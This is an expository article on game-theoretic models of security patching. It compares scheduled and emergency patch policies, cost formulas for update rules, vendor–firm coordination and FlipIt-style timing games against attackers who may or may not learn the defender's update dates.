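# Scheduled and Emergency Patching in Security Games: How Defenders Respond to Observed Attacks and How Attackers Adapt

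## Patches, alarms and the game between attacker and defender

Security games are mathematical models of the contest between a defender, who runs a computer system, and an attacker, who wants to break into it. One family of these models deals with when the defender should install patches, which repair the flaws that people keep finding in software. The defender can patch on a fixed schedule, as an emergency when something looks wrong, or in some mixture of the two. The defender's rule can change when attackers strike, how openly they act and which methods of attack they hold in reserve. Most of the tools for finding the best rule for the defender come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions.

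### Flaws, exploits and windows

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Far more vulnerabilities exist than have been seen exploited. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who counted some 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the public CVE catalogue that year by early November and 217 added to the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, or about one for every 440. The true share must be higher, since the list can include only flaws whose exploitation somebody noticed.

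A patch is any change that stops an exploit from working. It is usually a corrected version of the software, but it can also be a new rule in a firewall, which filters network traffic. The rule can block the traffic an exploit depends on while leaving the flaw itself in place. An alarm is a signal that an attack may be under way, such as a monitoring program flagging a login at a strange hour. An alarm raised when there is no attack is a false alarm, and an attacker can also get in without setting off an alarm.

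The update window is the time between two successive updates, during which the defence does not change. It is easy to confuse with the exposure window, which runs from the moment someone can exploit a flaw until the defender has patched the system against it. CVE-2026-56155, a flaw from 2026, shows how much the two windows can differ. It affects Active Directory Federation Services, a Windows Server component that lets staff sign in to several services with one account, and it allows an intruder to gain greater privileges.

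| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Microsoft's monthly release, without a fix for the flaw |
| Before 14 July | Attackers are already exploiting the flaw |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases a fix, at first in an "audit" mode that gives administrators time to check permissions |
| 14 September | Microsoft reminds administrators that enforcement is a month away |
| October | Enforcement begins: supported servers correct the permissions by default |

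The July facts come from Krebs on Security (2026) and the later ones from Microsoft's *Windows message center*. The update window before the fix was 35 days. The exposure window opened on an unknown day before 14 July and closed on each server once it had the right permissions. That happened in July if the administrator acted at once, and in October if the administrator left it to Microsoft. Administrators have to correct Windows Server 2012 by hand, so the window there could stay open indefinitely.

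### Two kinds of patching and two calendars

Scheduled patching means updating at times fixed in advance, whether or not anyone has seen an attack. Emergency patching means updating outside the schedule because of an alarm, an observed attack or a severe new flaw. Emergency patching is not always faster, since a firm that updates every Tuesday may close a hole sooner than one whose emergency procedure takes ten days.

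According to White and Irwin's *Monthly Patch Release Schedules* (2006), software vendors used to release each patch when it was ready, so administrators had to check for news daily or weekly, and many fell behind. Microsoft was the first to announce a predictable cycle, choosing the second Tuesday of each month, now known as Patch Tuesday. Oracle began its own programme in January 2005 and chose a quarterly schedule. According to its *Critical Patch Update and Security Alert Programs Frequently Asked Questions*, Oracle wanted a fixed public schedule to lower its customers' security management costs.

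Farhang and Grossklags (2016), in *FlipLeakage*, plotted Microsoft's releases from March 2015 to March 2016 and found them almost perfectly periodic. Only two updates fell outside the schedule, one for Internet Explorer and one for a font driver flaw that let attackers run their own code remotely. Oracle's releases from July 2013 to January 2016 were also almost periodic. They used this evidence to justify a model in which the defender moves at equal intervals against a hidden attacker, and left out-of-schedule updates for future work. The plots show only when vendors publish updates, which defenders still have to install. WindowsForum (2026), in *Microsoft's 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk*, reported that fewer than half of a sample of enterprise devices had installed an update two weeks after its release.

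Both calendars remain in use, with more updates released on and off schedule. In *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026), Microsoft kept its monthly schedule for software that customers run themselves, while it updates its cloud services continuously. It still reserves "out-of-band" releases, which are updates outside the schedule, for cases that warrant them, but in May it told customers to prepare for more of them.

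Oracle's schedule has changed more. Its large cumulative updates still come on the third Tuesday of January, April, July and October. On 28 May 2026 it added smaller updates for critical flaws, which now come on the third Tuesday of the other months. Oracle issues a Security Alert for fixes too urgent for either. Its *Critical Patch Updates, Critical Security Patch Updates, Security Alerts and Bulletins* lists one alert dated 2024, two dated 2025 and five dated 2026, as of early December. One of the five, for Java, came out on 21 October (Oracle, *Security Alert CVE-2026-91403 Released*, 2026), the day after the quarterly update.

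The number of patches has grown much faster than the number of release days. Microsoft fixed about 1,090 flaws in November 2026, after a record 1,413 in October (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). A year earlier, the average was around 100 a month, according to Krebs. Microsoft attributes much of the increase to artificial intelligence, which it says helps engineers and outside researchers find flaws. Oracle's October release held 1,295 patches for 1,209 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*), and Oracle (2026) announced another 652 patches for November in what it describes as its smaller format. Adobe instead split its monthly release in two, which Zero Day Initiative (2026), in *The July 2026 Security Update Review*, welcomed as a way to keep each batch manageable.

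### Why neither kind is free

A scheduled update takes up working time even in a month when nobody attacks, because staff have to test it and restart machines. Farhang and Grossklags add that a more thorough system reset also involves reissuing passwords and cryptographic keys. According to White and Irwin, vendors claim two direct benefits for a schedule. Patches are better because engineers have time to test them, and administrators can plan better because they know the date. White and Irwin also cite Eschelbeck's measurements. In 2004 it took 21 days to patch half the vulnerable machines facing the internet and 62 days to patch half of those on internal networks. A year later the figures were 19 and 48, and administrators installed scheduled patches 18% faster. White and Irwin don't attribute all of the improvement to scheduling, since patching tools and publicity improved in the same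 period.

A patch can be faulty even when there was time to test it. Microsoft's scheduled update of 8 September 2026 caused Remote Desktop Services to stop responding on some machines, which could keep people from signing in, and it broke certain shared folders and audio devices. Microsoft released an out-of-band fix six days later. Defenders may therefore need an emergency update because of a faulty patch rather than an attack.

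Emergency patching reduces waiting time, but it causes an unplanned interruption and leaves less time for testing. After a false alarm, the defender has these drawbacks with no benefit. An emergency can also require more than one installation. In October 2026, Oracle (2026) issued an alert for two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The flaws let attackers run code on a server without logging in. Oracle released patches for the affected products in stages, so a customer with several of them could face several emergencies from the same cause.

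White and Irwin argue that whether a vendor can acceptably wait for the next scheduled patch date depends on who knows about the flaw. If its finder has told only the vendor, they argue, holding the patch for a few weeks adds little danger. This assumes that few attackers find the same flaw independently, which White and Irwin concede is an informed guess. If details or an exploit are already circulating, each day of waiting prolongs attacks that the vendor could have cut short.

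Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new and work out what was fixed. Rapid7 (2026) noted that several flaws Microsoft patched in May 2026 were on the US list of exploited vulnerabilities within days. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme, said that only one of November's flaws was already under attack when the patches came out. He attributed this to AI being better at reverse-engineering patches than at finding new bugs in closed-source software. If he is right, the danger increasingly comes after a patch is released, while defenders are still installing it.

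### A small patching game

The attacker's best choice depends on what the defender does, and vice versa. A game describes this dependence exactly by specifying the players, the strategies open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Suppose a firm learns of a flaw in its web server some days before its next scheduled update. It can make an emergency patch now or wait, and an attacker with an exploit can strike or hold back. The firm loses 2 in working time if it makes the emergency patch and 10 if the attacker breaks in. The attacker gains 6 from a break-in and loses 3 on a failed attempt. The numbers are illustrative, and each cell lists the defender's payoff first.

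| | Attacker strikes | Attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender patches now** | −2, −3 | −2, 0 |
| **Defender waits** | −10, 6 | 0, 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the attacker strikes, the defender's best response is to patch, because the defender loses 2 by patching and 10 by waiting. If the attacker holds back, the defender's best response is to wait. The attacker's best response is to strike if the defender waits and to hold back if the defender patches. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium, because in every cell one player would do better by switching strategies.

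The game has an equilibrium only if the players can randomise, which game theorists call using a mixed strategy. Let the defender patch with probability *p*. The attacker's expected payoff is −3*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 9*p*, from striking and 0 from holding back, so the attacker is indifferent at *p* = 2/3. Let the attacker strike with probability *q*. The defender loses 10*q* on average by waiting and 2 by patching, so the defender is indifferent at *q* = 1/5. When the defender patches two times in three and the attacker strikes one time in five, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. On average, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains nothing.

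If the defender's loss from a break-in rose to 20, the defender would still patch two times in three in equilibrium, because that rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs. But the attacker would strike less often, only one time in ten.

So far neither player has known the other's plan. Suppose instead that the defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. If the defender credibly announces that it will patch with probability slightly above 2/3, attacking now has a slightly negative expected payoff, so the attacker holds back. The defender patches about as often as before, but because the attacks have stopped, its only loss is from patching, and its average loss falls from 2 to about 2 × 2/3 = 1.33.

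That saving depends on what the attacker can see. The defender announces the probability of patching but not the result of each draw. If the attacker also learned the result, it would strike every time the defender waited, and the defender's average loss would be 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*). The defender would then do best to patch every time, for a loss of 2, and randomising would have no benefit. Public release calendars come closer to this case. Oracle lists its next four release dates and publishes an advance notice on the Thursday before each release. Farhang and Grossklags accordingly assume that the attacker can see the defender's moves, but that the defender of a quietly compromised system cannot see the attacker's.

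In the table, timing plays no part and both players know all the payoffs. Most models that matter for patching have players choose when to act instead of choosing between two actions, and some don't assume that the payoffs are known. One way to handle unknown payoffs is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each, and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. In the example, a defender who doesn't know the payoffs could learn over many rounds how often to patch. But an attacker may be learning in the same rounds, which would keep changing the behaviour the defender is learning to counter.

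The models differ in what triggers an update, which may be the clock, an alarm, a confirmed attack, or some combination. They also differ in what each side observes, including whether the attacker can tell when the last update took place and whether the defender can tell that an attack has happened. Finally, they differ in whether the attacker reacts to the defender's rule, which can matter a great deal, as the small game shows. If the attacker struck one time in ten whatever the defender did, the firm would lose 1 on average by waiting and 2 by patching, so it would do best never to patch outside its schedule. If the attacker notices that policy and responds to it, the firm loses 10.

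## Fixed schedules and emergency triggers against attackers who do not react

When attackers strike at a rate that does not depend on the defender's patching rule, the defender only has to balance the disruption of patching against the risk of delay, as when deciding how often to service a lorry. This problem has exact solutions, which a firm can use to decide when to keep to a fixed schedule and when to override it for a severe flaw.

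### What updating costs and what waiting costs

Dey, Lahiri and Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management*, compare five rules for deciding when a firm should update. In their model, patches arrive at random and independently of one another, at an average rate λ, and each repairs one flaw. Until the firm installs the patch, the flaw causes a constant expected loss per day from attacks, called its severity. Severities follow an exponential distribution, so most flaws are minor and a few are grave. The model represents the attacker only through this daily loss, which starts when the patch arrives and whose size does not depend on the firm's behavior.

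An update installs every waiting patch at once. It has a setup cost, for testing and restarting machines, which is the same for one patch or twenty. An update the firm didn't schedule also has a disruption cost.

The formulas are much shorter if time is measured in average gaps between patches and money in what an average unpatched flaw costs over one such gap. In these units, c_s is the setup cost and c_d is the disruption cost. As an illustration, a firm that receives one patch a week on average, loses $1,000 a week to an average unpatched flaw and spends $2,000 on setup for each update has a c_s of 2. For this firm, an average cost of 2.0 means $2,000 a week.

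The five rules are:

- **Time-based:** update at equal intervals of length *x*.
- **Patch-count:** update when *m* patches have arrived.
- **Total-severity:** update when the severities of the waiting patches add up to more than *y*.
- **Single-severity:** update when a patch arrives whose own severity is above *z*. Dey and colleagues call this emergency control.
- **Hybrid:** update at time *x* after the last update, or as soon as total severity passes *y*, whichever comes first.

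Only the time-based rule fixes every date in advance. Under the patch-count, total-severity and single-severity rules, a firm pays c_s + c_d for each update. Under a hybrid rule, it pays c_d only when the severity trigger goes off before the scheduled date. All the triggers depend on published patches, which the firm can see without error, rather than on alarms or observed attacks.

### The best fixed interval

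Suppose the firm updates every *x* gaps. On average *x* patches arrive in each update window. Their arrival times fall evenly across the window, so the average patch waits *x*/2, and waiting costs *x* × *x*/2 = *x*²/2 per window. Adding the setup cost and dividing by the length of the window gives the average cost per gap:

cost = (c_s + *x*²/2) / *x* = c_s/*x* + *x*/2

A longer window spreads the setup cost more thinly but leaves flaws open for longer. The slope of the cost is −c_s/*x*² + 1/2, which is zero when *x*² = 2c_s. The second derivative, 2c_s/*x*³, is positive, so this point is the minimum, and the best interval is

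*x*\* = √(2c_s)

At the best interval, setup and waiting each cost √(2c_s)/2, for a total of √(2c_s). With c_s = 2, the firm should update every two weeks, at a cost of $1,000 a week for updates and $1,000 a week for open flaws.

Updating every three weeks would cost the firm about 8% more than the minimum, and updating every four weeks would cost 25% more. A firm can therefore adjust its interval slightly to fit a convenient calendar at little extra cost, provided the rate of attack is independent of the interval.

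### Rules that wait for a trigger

Under the patch-count rule, the first of *m* patches waits for *m* − 1 more arrivals, the next for *m* − 2, and the last doesn't wait. The waits add up to *m*(*m* − 1)/2 gaps, and the window lasts *m* gaps on average. The average cost is therefore (c_s + c_d)/*m* + (*m* − 1)/2, and the best *m* is one of the whole numbers on either side of √(2(c_s + c_d)).

Under the total-severity rule, about *y* patches fit below the trigger on average, and one more crosses it, so the window lasts *y* + 1 gaps. The first gap costs nothing, because no flaw is waiting yet. Over the other *y* gaps the running cost averages *y*/2, which adds up to *y*²/2. Hence

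cost = (c_s + c_d + *y*²/2) / (*y* + 1)

and the best trigger is *y*\* = √(1 + 2(c_s + c_d)) − 1. The minimum cost turns out to be the same number as the best trigger.

The reason for this also explains why the total-severity rule is hard to improve on. Suppose a patch has just arrived and the firm must choose between updating now and waiting for the next one. Waiting costs the total severity of the flaws now open, while updating starts a new window, which costs the long-run average. So the firm should wait while total severity is below the average cost and update once it is above. Total severity can only grow until the next update, so the firm never has a reason to reverse its decision. Once the firm knows total severity, the number of patches waiting, the severity of the worst one and the days since the last update don't help it predict future costs, because arrivals are independent of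 the past.

So no other rule that incurs the disruption cost every time can be cheaper than the total-severity rule. A firm that counts patches will update for three minor flaws as readily as for three severe ones. A firm that considers only the severity of each individual flaw may leave a dozen moderate flaws open because none of them reaches the limit. Dey and colleagues prove the result differently. They subtract the minimum cost of the total-severity rule from that of each rival and show that the difference is never negative.

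Under the single-severity rule, the average cost at limit *z* is (c_s + c_d)e^(−*z*) + e^*z* − 1 − *z*, which is lowest at *z*\* = ln((1 + √(1 + 4(c_s + c_d)))/2). The table gives the best setting and its cost for each of the four pure rules when c_s = 2, first with a small disruption cost and then with a large one.

| Rule | Best setting, c_d = 1 | Cost | Best setting, c_d = 6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
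| Total-severity | total above 1.65 | 1.65 | total above 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Single-severity | one flaw above 0.83 | 1.77 | one flaw above 1.22 | 3.53 |
| Patch-count | 2 or 3 patches | 2.00 | 4 patches | 3.50 |
| Time-based | every 2 gaps | 2.00 | every 2 gaps | 2.00 |

When an unplanned update adds $1,000 of disruption, the firm does best to watch total severity, which saves about $350 a week compared with its fortnightly schedule. When it adds $6,000, the firm does best to keep to the schedule, since watching total severity would cost over $1,100 a week more.

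### When the schedule is cheaper

The schedule costs less than the total-severity rule when √(2c_s) < √(1 + 2(c_s + c_d)) − 1. Adding 1 to both sides and squaring gives

2c_s + 2√(2c_s) + 1 < 1 + 2c_s + 2c_d

and almost everything cancels, leaving c_d > √(2c_s). The right-hand side is also the cost of the schedule per gap. So a firm should prefer the schedule exactly when the disruption from one unplanned update costs more than the schedule does over one average gap between patches. In the example the break-even point is c_d = 2, or $2,000, where both rules cost 2.0.

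In ordinary units, the schedule is better when the disruption cost exceeds √(2 × setup cost × average severity / λ). More frequent patches favour the schedule, and more dangerous flaws favour the trigger. Microsoft's monthly count rose roughly tenfold in a year. If λ rose that much and nothing else changed, the best interval and the break-even disruption cost would both fall to about a third of their previous values.

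That calculation shouldn't be applied to Microsoft's patches alone. Testing a thousand patches surely costs more than testing a hundred, but the model uses the same setup cost for any number. Microsoft's patches also come mostly in a monthly bundle rather than independently. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams (2012), in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, give the usual argument for assuming random arrivals: a firm running many vendors' software sees no regular pattern in the combined stream. That argument is weaker where a few large vendors supply most of the patches.

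### Keeping a schedule with an override

Of the five rules, the hybrid is closest to the practice of large vendors, which use a calendar for most patches and make exceptions for severe ones. Dey and colleagues prove that the best hybrid has a scheduled interval at least as long as that of the best pure schedule, and a severity trigger at least as high as that of the best pure total-severity rule.

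This is because each part reduces the need for the other. The firm can wait longer between scheduled updates because the override will clear a dangerous build-up before the next date. It can also tolerate a larger build-up before declaring an emergency because the next scheduled update will clear it without any disruption cost. As c_d rises, the best interval shortens and the best trigger goes up. In the limit, the firm stops using emergency updates and the hybrid becomes the pure schedule. When c_d is zero, a planned date has no advantage and the hybrid becomes the pure total-severity rule.

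When c_s = 2 and c_d = 2, the two pure rules break even at a cost of 2.0. A hybrid with both the interval and the trigger set at 3 costs about 1.91, and about 42% of its updates are emergencies. Even in this break-even case, the hybrid saves less than 5%. The choice between a schedule and a trigger matters more when one is clearly better, as at c_d = 6 in the table.

### Patching too early

Dey and colleagues assume that patches work. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, considered the risk that they don't. A patch is either faulty or sound from the day of release, but users discover which only by running it. So the chance that a patch will turn out faulty, given that nobody has complained yet, falls as the patch ages. Meanwhile the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw rises, as more people get hold of tools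 for exploiting it. Beattie and colleagues advise patching at the earliest time *t* when

p_fail(*t*) × recovery cost + patching cost ≤ p_breach(*t*) × breach cost

If installing a patch costs almost nothing, and a breach costs *C* times as much to clean up as a bad patch, this reduces to p_fail(*t*) ≤ *C* × p_breach(*t*).

To estimate p_fail, they examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the public CVE catalogue, of which 112 had a patch to assess. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or about one in six, as co-author Shostack wrote on the Bugtraq mailing list. Half of the faults were found within about 17 days, but one took 500 days. With *C* = 3, a firm would install a patch on the day of release only if it estimated the chance of a breach at more than about 6%. After 17 days without a complaint, about one remaining patch in ten would still be faulty, and the threshold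 would fall to a little over 3%.

They had no comparable data for p_breach, which differs from site to site, so they looked only at the curve of faults. It flattens after about 10 days and again after about 30, and they suggest patching at one of those two points. They acknowledge that this pattern may be due to chance, since the sample has only 20 faulty patches. The data also come from a period when, according to a study they cite, exploitation peaked long after the fix came out. Rapid7 observed that some flaws from May 2026 were under attack within days, which makes a ten-day wait look much riskier now.

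In general, a firm should wait to patch as long as another day reduces the expected loss from a bad patch by more than it adds to the expected loss from a breach. Beattie and colleagues instead say that the best time to patch is where the falling risk and the rising risk cross, because total risk is lowest there, but the total is not generally lowest where the curves cross. Suppose the expected loss from a bad patch starts at $10,000 and falls by $1,000 a day to zero, while the expected loss from a breach starts at zero and rises by $200 a day. The curves cross after 8.3 days, when they add up to about $3,300, but on day 10 they add up to $2,000. In the time-based model above, the crossing point and the minimum coincide only because of the particular shapes of c_s/*x* and *x*/2.

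The study adds a reason why emergency patching is expensive. A firm that installs a patch on the day it comes out is the one that finds the faults. Some of what Dey and colleagues call disruption therefore comes from installing the patch early, and it falls with each day that other firms run the patch first.

### How organisations mix the two

Real patching takes place in stages, and a firm can often reduce its exposure before the patch is ready. Beres, Griffin and colleagues (2008), in *Analysing the Performance of Security Solutions to Reduce Vulnerability Exposure Window*, studied how security managers in several large organisations make patching decisions and built a simulation of the process. It includes a standard patching route, an emergency route, and stopgaps such as signatures that let antivirus or intrusion-prevention software recognise a known attack. Outside events, such as the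 publication of exploit code or the appearance of malware, happen at random times that the firm's decisions don't affect.

Their measure of success is the time from public disclosure of a flaw until the organisation believes it has dealt with the risk, often taken as the point when about 95% of machines have the patch. According to Ioannidis and colleagues, who summarise the work, the simulations show how much this time shrinks with better early stopgaps and faster patch deployment. Because the measure starts at disclosure, it leaves out any period when attackers know of a flaw and the public doesn't. That period could be a large part of the exposure window for CVE-2026-56155, which attackers were exploiting before Microsoft had released a fix. The measure also counts the risk as over when about 5% of machines may still be vulnerable.

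In *Optimizing Network Patching Policy Decisions*, Beres and Griffin (2012) model the total disruption from patching network devices as the disruption from planned patching plus the expected disruption from emergency patching. A more relaxed timetable reduces the first but increases the second, so they use simulation to find the timetable with the lowest total for a given threat level and risk tolerance.

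The best mix of regular and emergency updates also depends on what an organisation cares about. Ioannidis and colleagues compare a military organisation and a financial firm. Each incurs a loss when confidentiality, availability or security spending moves away from its target. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared deviations, so one large deviation adds much more to it than two small ones. For network equipment, the military organisation weights confidentiality at 0.9 and availability at 0.5, while the financial firm weights both at 0.5. Patches arrive at random, and each fixes a flaw that lowers confidentiality and availability until someone installs the patch. The manager chooses the number of regular updates for the year in advance and can add emergency updates during it.

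They simulated a year of patches for network equipment and for client machines (staff computers). Network patches come out about six times a year and fix serious flaws. Client patches come out about three and a half times as often, but the flaws they fix have, on average, less than a third of the impact. The results below assume that an emergency update costs three times as much as a regular one.

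| | Emergency updates in the year | Longest wait for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Military, network | 6 | 0.5 days |
| Military, client | 5 | 6 days |
| Financial, network | 0.75 | 3.5 days |
| Financial, client | 2.2 | 10 days |

The military installs every network patch as an emergency, and both organisations let client patches wait several days. Ioannidis and colleagues also write that both organisations apply most network patches as soon as they become available, which fits the military figures much better than the financial ones. When the cost ratio goes much above 3, the military organisation abruptly changes from patching its network at once to waiting about seven days. Seven days is the upper end of the range the program searched, so only the abruptness of the change is meaningful.

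These are illustrations rather than measurements. The weights came from discussions with practitioners, and Ioannidis and colleagues leave a rigorous estimate of preferences for later work. The results still point in the same direction as those of the exact model. A military organisation that gives little weight to interruption costs relies on emergency updates, like a firm with a low c_d, while the financial firm behaves like one with a higher c_d.

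### When the vendor has a schedule too

The models so far take the arrival of patches as given. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) instead models a game in which the vendor chooses when to release patches and the firm chooses when to install them. Each has its own costs, and neither bears all the damage from an attack. In the benchmark case, a single planner who sets both schedules to minimise the combined loss would synchronise them.

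For example, suppose a vendor releases patches every 30 days. A firm that updates every 45 days installs successive patches after waits of 0, 15 and 30 days, and then the pattern repeats, so its average wait is 15 days. A firm that updates every 60 days alternates between waits of 0 and 30 days, which also averages 15 days. The 60-day cycle gives the same protection with a quarter fewer updates. The 45-day cycle is wasteful because some of its updates happen when the newest patch is already 15 days old.

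When the vendor and the firm each look after their own interests, their release and update cycles may not match. A vendor that finds releases expensive may publish less often than the firm would like, and a firm that finds updates expensive may skip releases. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang examine two remedies: cost sharing, in which the vendor pays part of the firm's cost of updating, and liability, in which the vendor pays part of the damage when an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw.

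They find that cost sharing can synchronise the two cycles and achieve the planner's result, while liability alone can't unless the cycles were already synchronised without it. The incentives probably explain this. Cost sharing makes the firm more willing to update and discourages the vendor from publishing needlessly often. Liability encourages the vendor to publish sooner, but it also covers part of the firm's damage, which weakens the firm's incentive to install patches.

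Oracle's fixed quarterly patch dates, which it justified as a way to lower customers' costs, are a kind of synchronisation without payment. The vendor's calendar also determines when attackers see the patches, but the attacker in this game doesn't respond to either calendar.

### Whether attacks ignore the policy

The assumption that attackers do not react is reasonable for a small firm facing automated attacks. Beattie and colleagues cite the Honeynet Project, whose researchers put deliberately vulnerable machines on the internet to observe attacks. An old Linux system with flaws that had been public for months could last only a few days before scanning tools found it and broke in. The people running such tools try every address they can reach, and don't know or care when a particular machine's owner installs updates. If one firm moves from a monthly to a fortnightly cycle, the scanning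 continues as before, so the firm can treat the rate of attack as fixed and use the formulas.

The assumption that attackers do not react fails when they build their exploits from the patches themselves. Swarup's *Remediation Graphs for Security Patch Management* describes attackers who reverse-engineer a patch and then release worms against the systems that haven't installed it. This is worthwhile only if enough systems are still unpatched when the worm is ready, so the number of attacks depends on how long defenders collectively wait. No single small firm changes that number much. But if thousands of firms each decide that a two-week interval is best for them, their combined delay makes worms more profitable to write and raises the running cost that each firm took as fixed. Beattie and colleagues note a related problem in a footnote. Their advice to wait would work much less well if everybody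 followed it, because somebody has to install a faulty patch before anybody else can learn that it is faulty.

A firm may not be able to see the mistake in its own records. Return to the firm that updates every two weeks, and suppose that the weekly damage from an average open flaw is $500 times the length of the interval in weeks, instead of a fixed $1,000, because a longer interval attracts more attackers. At two weeks the damage is still $1,000 a week. The manager measures that figure, uses it in √(2c_s), gets two weeks and concludes that the schedule is already the best one. But the true average cost is 2000/*X* + 250*X*² dollars a week for an interval of *X* weeks, which is lowest at about 11 days, where the firm would pay about $1,890 a week instead of $2,000. It would find this out only by changing the interval and seeing whether the attacks changed too.

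The loss is small in this example because the attackers react mildly and still strike at random moments within the window. An attacker who can learn the update dates can also choose when to strike. The whole calculation assumes an average wait of *x*/2, which would then no longer describe how long an intruder has.

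## What an attacker gains from a predictable update schedule

A fixed schedule protects a system much less if the attacker can learn the dates, because an attack just after one update gives the attacker control until the next. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) measures the difference with a game of the same name.

### The rules of FlipIt

A defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a computer, a password or an entire network. Either can move at any moment by paying a fixed cost, and whoever moved last controls the resource. Neither can see the other's moves. A player learns who had control only by moving, so players sometimes pay to take a resource they already control.

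A player's payoff is the share of time they spend in control minus their average move cost per unit of time. If time is measured in weeks, a move cost of 4 equals the value of four weeks of control.

The attacker moves by breaking in successfully, and the cost of a move includes finding a new way in if the last update closed the old one. A defender's move is a thorough clean-up. Van Dijk and colleagues give the examples of patching every machine in a network, changing all the passwords and reinstalling the critical servers. In the basic game the defender never receives an alarm, so all patching is scheduled.

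### Two players who move at fixed intervals

Suppose the defender updates every *x* weeks and the attacker strikes every *a* weeks. Each makes the first move at a random time, so neither can predict the other's dates. If the defender moves at least as often as the attacker, a given update window contains a strike with probability *x*/*a*. The strike lands at a random point in the window, so the attacker keeps control for *x*/2 weeks on average. With *k*_D for the defender's cost per move and *k*_A for the attacker's, the payoffs are

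defender: 1 − *x*/(2*a*) − *k*_D/*x*

attacker: *x*/(2*a*) − *k*_A/*a*

If the attacker moves more often than the defender, the defender gets *a*/(2*x*) − *k*_D/*x* and the attacker gets 1 − *a*/(2*x*) − *k*_A/*a*.

Suppose updates cost less than strikes. Each strike costs the attacker *k*_A and yields *x*/2 weeks of control on average. If *x* is more than 2*k*_A, the attacker gains by striking more often. If *x* is less, strikes cost more than they yield and the attacker should stop. An equilibrium in which both players move therefore requires *x* = 2*k*_A, where the attacker is indifferent to how often it strikes.

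For a given *a*, the defender minimises *k*_D/*x* + *x*/(2*a*) by setting *x* = √(2*k*_D*a*). The same square-root rule gives the best fixed interval when attacks ignore the schedule. This *x* equals 2*k*_A only if *a* = 2*k*_A²/*k*_D.

If each update costs the defender 1 and each strike costs the attacker 4, the defender updates every 8 weeks and the attacker strikes every 32. The attacker has control for an eighth of the time and its strikes cost an average of an eighth per week, so its payoff is 0. The defender has control the rest of the time, and its updates also cost an average of an eighth per week, so its payoff is 0.75. As in the small patching game, the defender's rate depends only on the attacker's costs. If updates cost more than strikes, the positions reverse and the defender's payoff is 0.

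Van Dijk and colleagues also compare equal intervals with other renewal strategies, in which a player draws each interval independently from the same distribution. They prove that equal intervals beat every other renewal strategy with the same average rate against an opponent who gets no feedback. Irregular intervals do worse because a strike at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap than in a short one. If the defender picks each interval at random between 4 and 12 weeks, the average is still 8 weeks, but a strike now yields 4.33 weeks of control on average instead of 4.

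The result still holds if the attacker knows the defender's rate, and the defender then gains by announcing it. If the defender commits to an interval slightly shorter than 8 weeks, each strike yields slightly less than it costs, so the attacker does not strike. The defender's only cost is then the updates, and its payoff rises from 0.75 to almost 0.875.

### An attacker who knows the dates

All of this depends on the attacker not knowing when the last update took place. Van Dijk and colleagues also consider a last-move attacker, who learns, on each move, exactly when the defender last moved. If the defender updates periodically, the attacker can work out every future update date from one such observation. Its best plan is then to strike immediately after each update, which gives it control all the time except for an initial period that doesn't affect the long-run average.

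If the defender still updates every 8 weeks, the attacker has permanent control at a cost of 4 every 8 weeks, so its payoff is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The defender's updates protect nothing, so its payoff is −1/8 = −0.125, less than the 0 it would get by never updating.

The defender can still deter the attacker, but only by updating more often. A strike now yields the whole window rather than half of it, so the attacker gives up only if the window is shorter than *k*_A, here 4 weeks. At exactly 4 weeks, the attacker breaks even. The table compares this attacker with one who knows the interval but not the dates, when each makes its best reply.

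| Defender updates every | Attacker's payoff, interval known | Defender's payoff, interval known | Attacker's payoff, dates known | Defender's payoff, dates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| just under 8 weeks | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
| just under 4 weeks | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the attacker knows the update dates, a defender who shortens the interval from 12 weeks to 6 is worse off, because it updates twice as often and still has no protection. Its payoff jumps by one unit when the interval falls below 4 weeks.

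Just below that point, the defender's payoff is close to 1 − *k*_D/*k*_A, which is positive only if an update costs the defender less than a break-in costs the attacker. If the attacker's cost fell from 4 to 2, the defender would have to update every two weeks for a payoff of 0.5. If it fell to 1, the defender would have to update weekly, and the payoff would be zero. If Childs is right to suggest that AI has become good at reverse-engineering patches, the cost of some attacks is falling. Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to reduce their own costs, for example by running systems on virtual machines, which staff can rebuild from a clean copy much more easily than a physical computer.

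According to *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, a defender facing a last-move attacker can either update fast enough to drive the attacker out or randomise the update times.

### Whether attackers can see updates

In *Mitigation of Targeted and Non-Targeted Covert Attacks as a Timing Game*, Laszka, Johnson and Grossklags (2013) argue that an attacker who profits continuously from a resource will necessarily notice losing it. For instance, an intruder who regularly reads a victim's email discovers a password reset at the next login. In their model, the attacker therefore sees every update immediately, without incurring the cost of a move.

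This assumption fits an intruder already inside better than one still outside. Firms often install patches late, so an outsider learns from the vendor's calendar only the earliest date the firm could have updated. A thief who has copied a database and left also has no reason to notice the next update.

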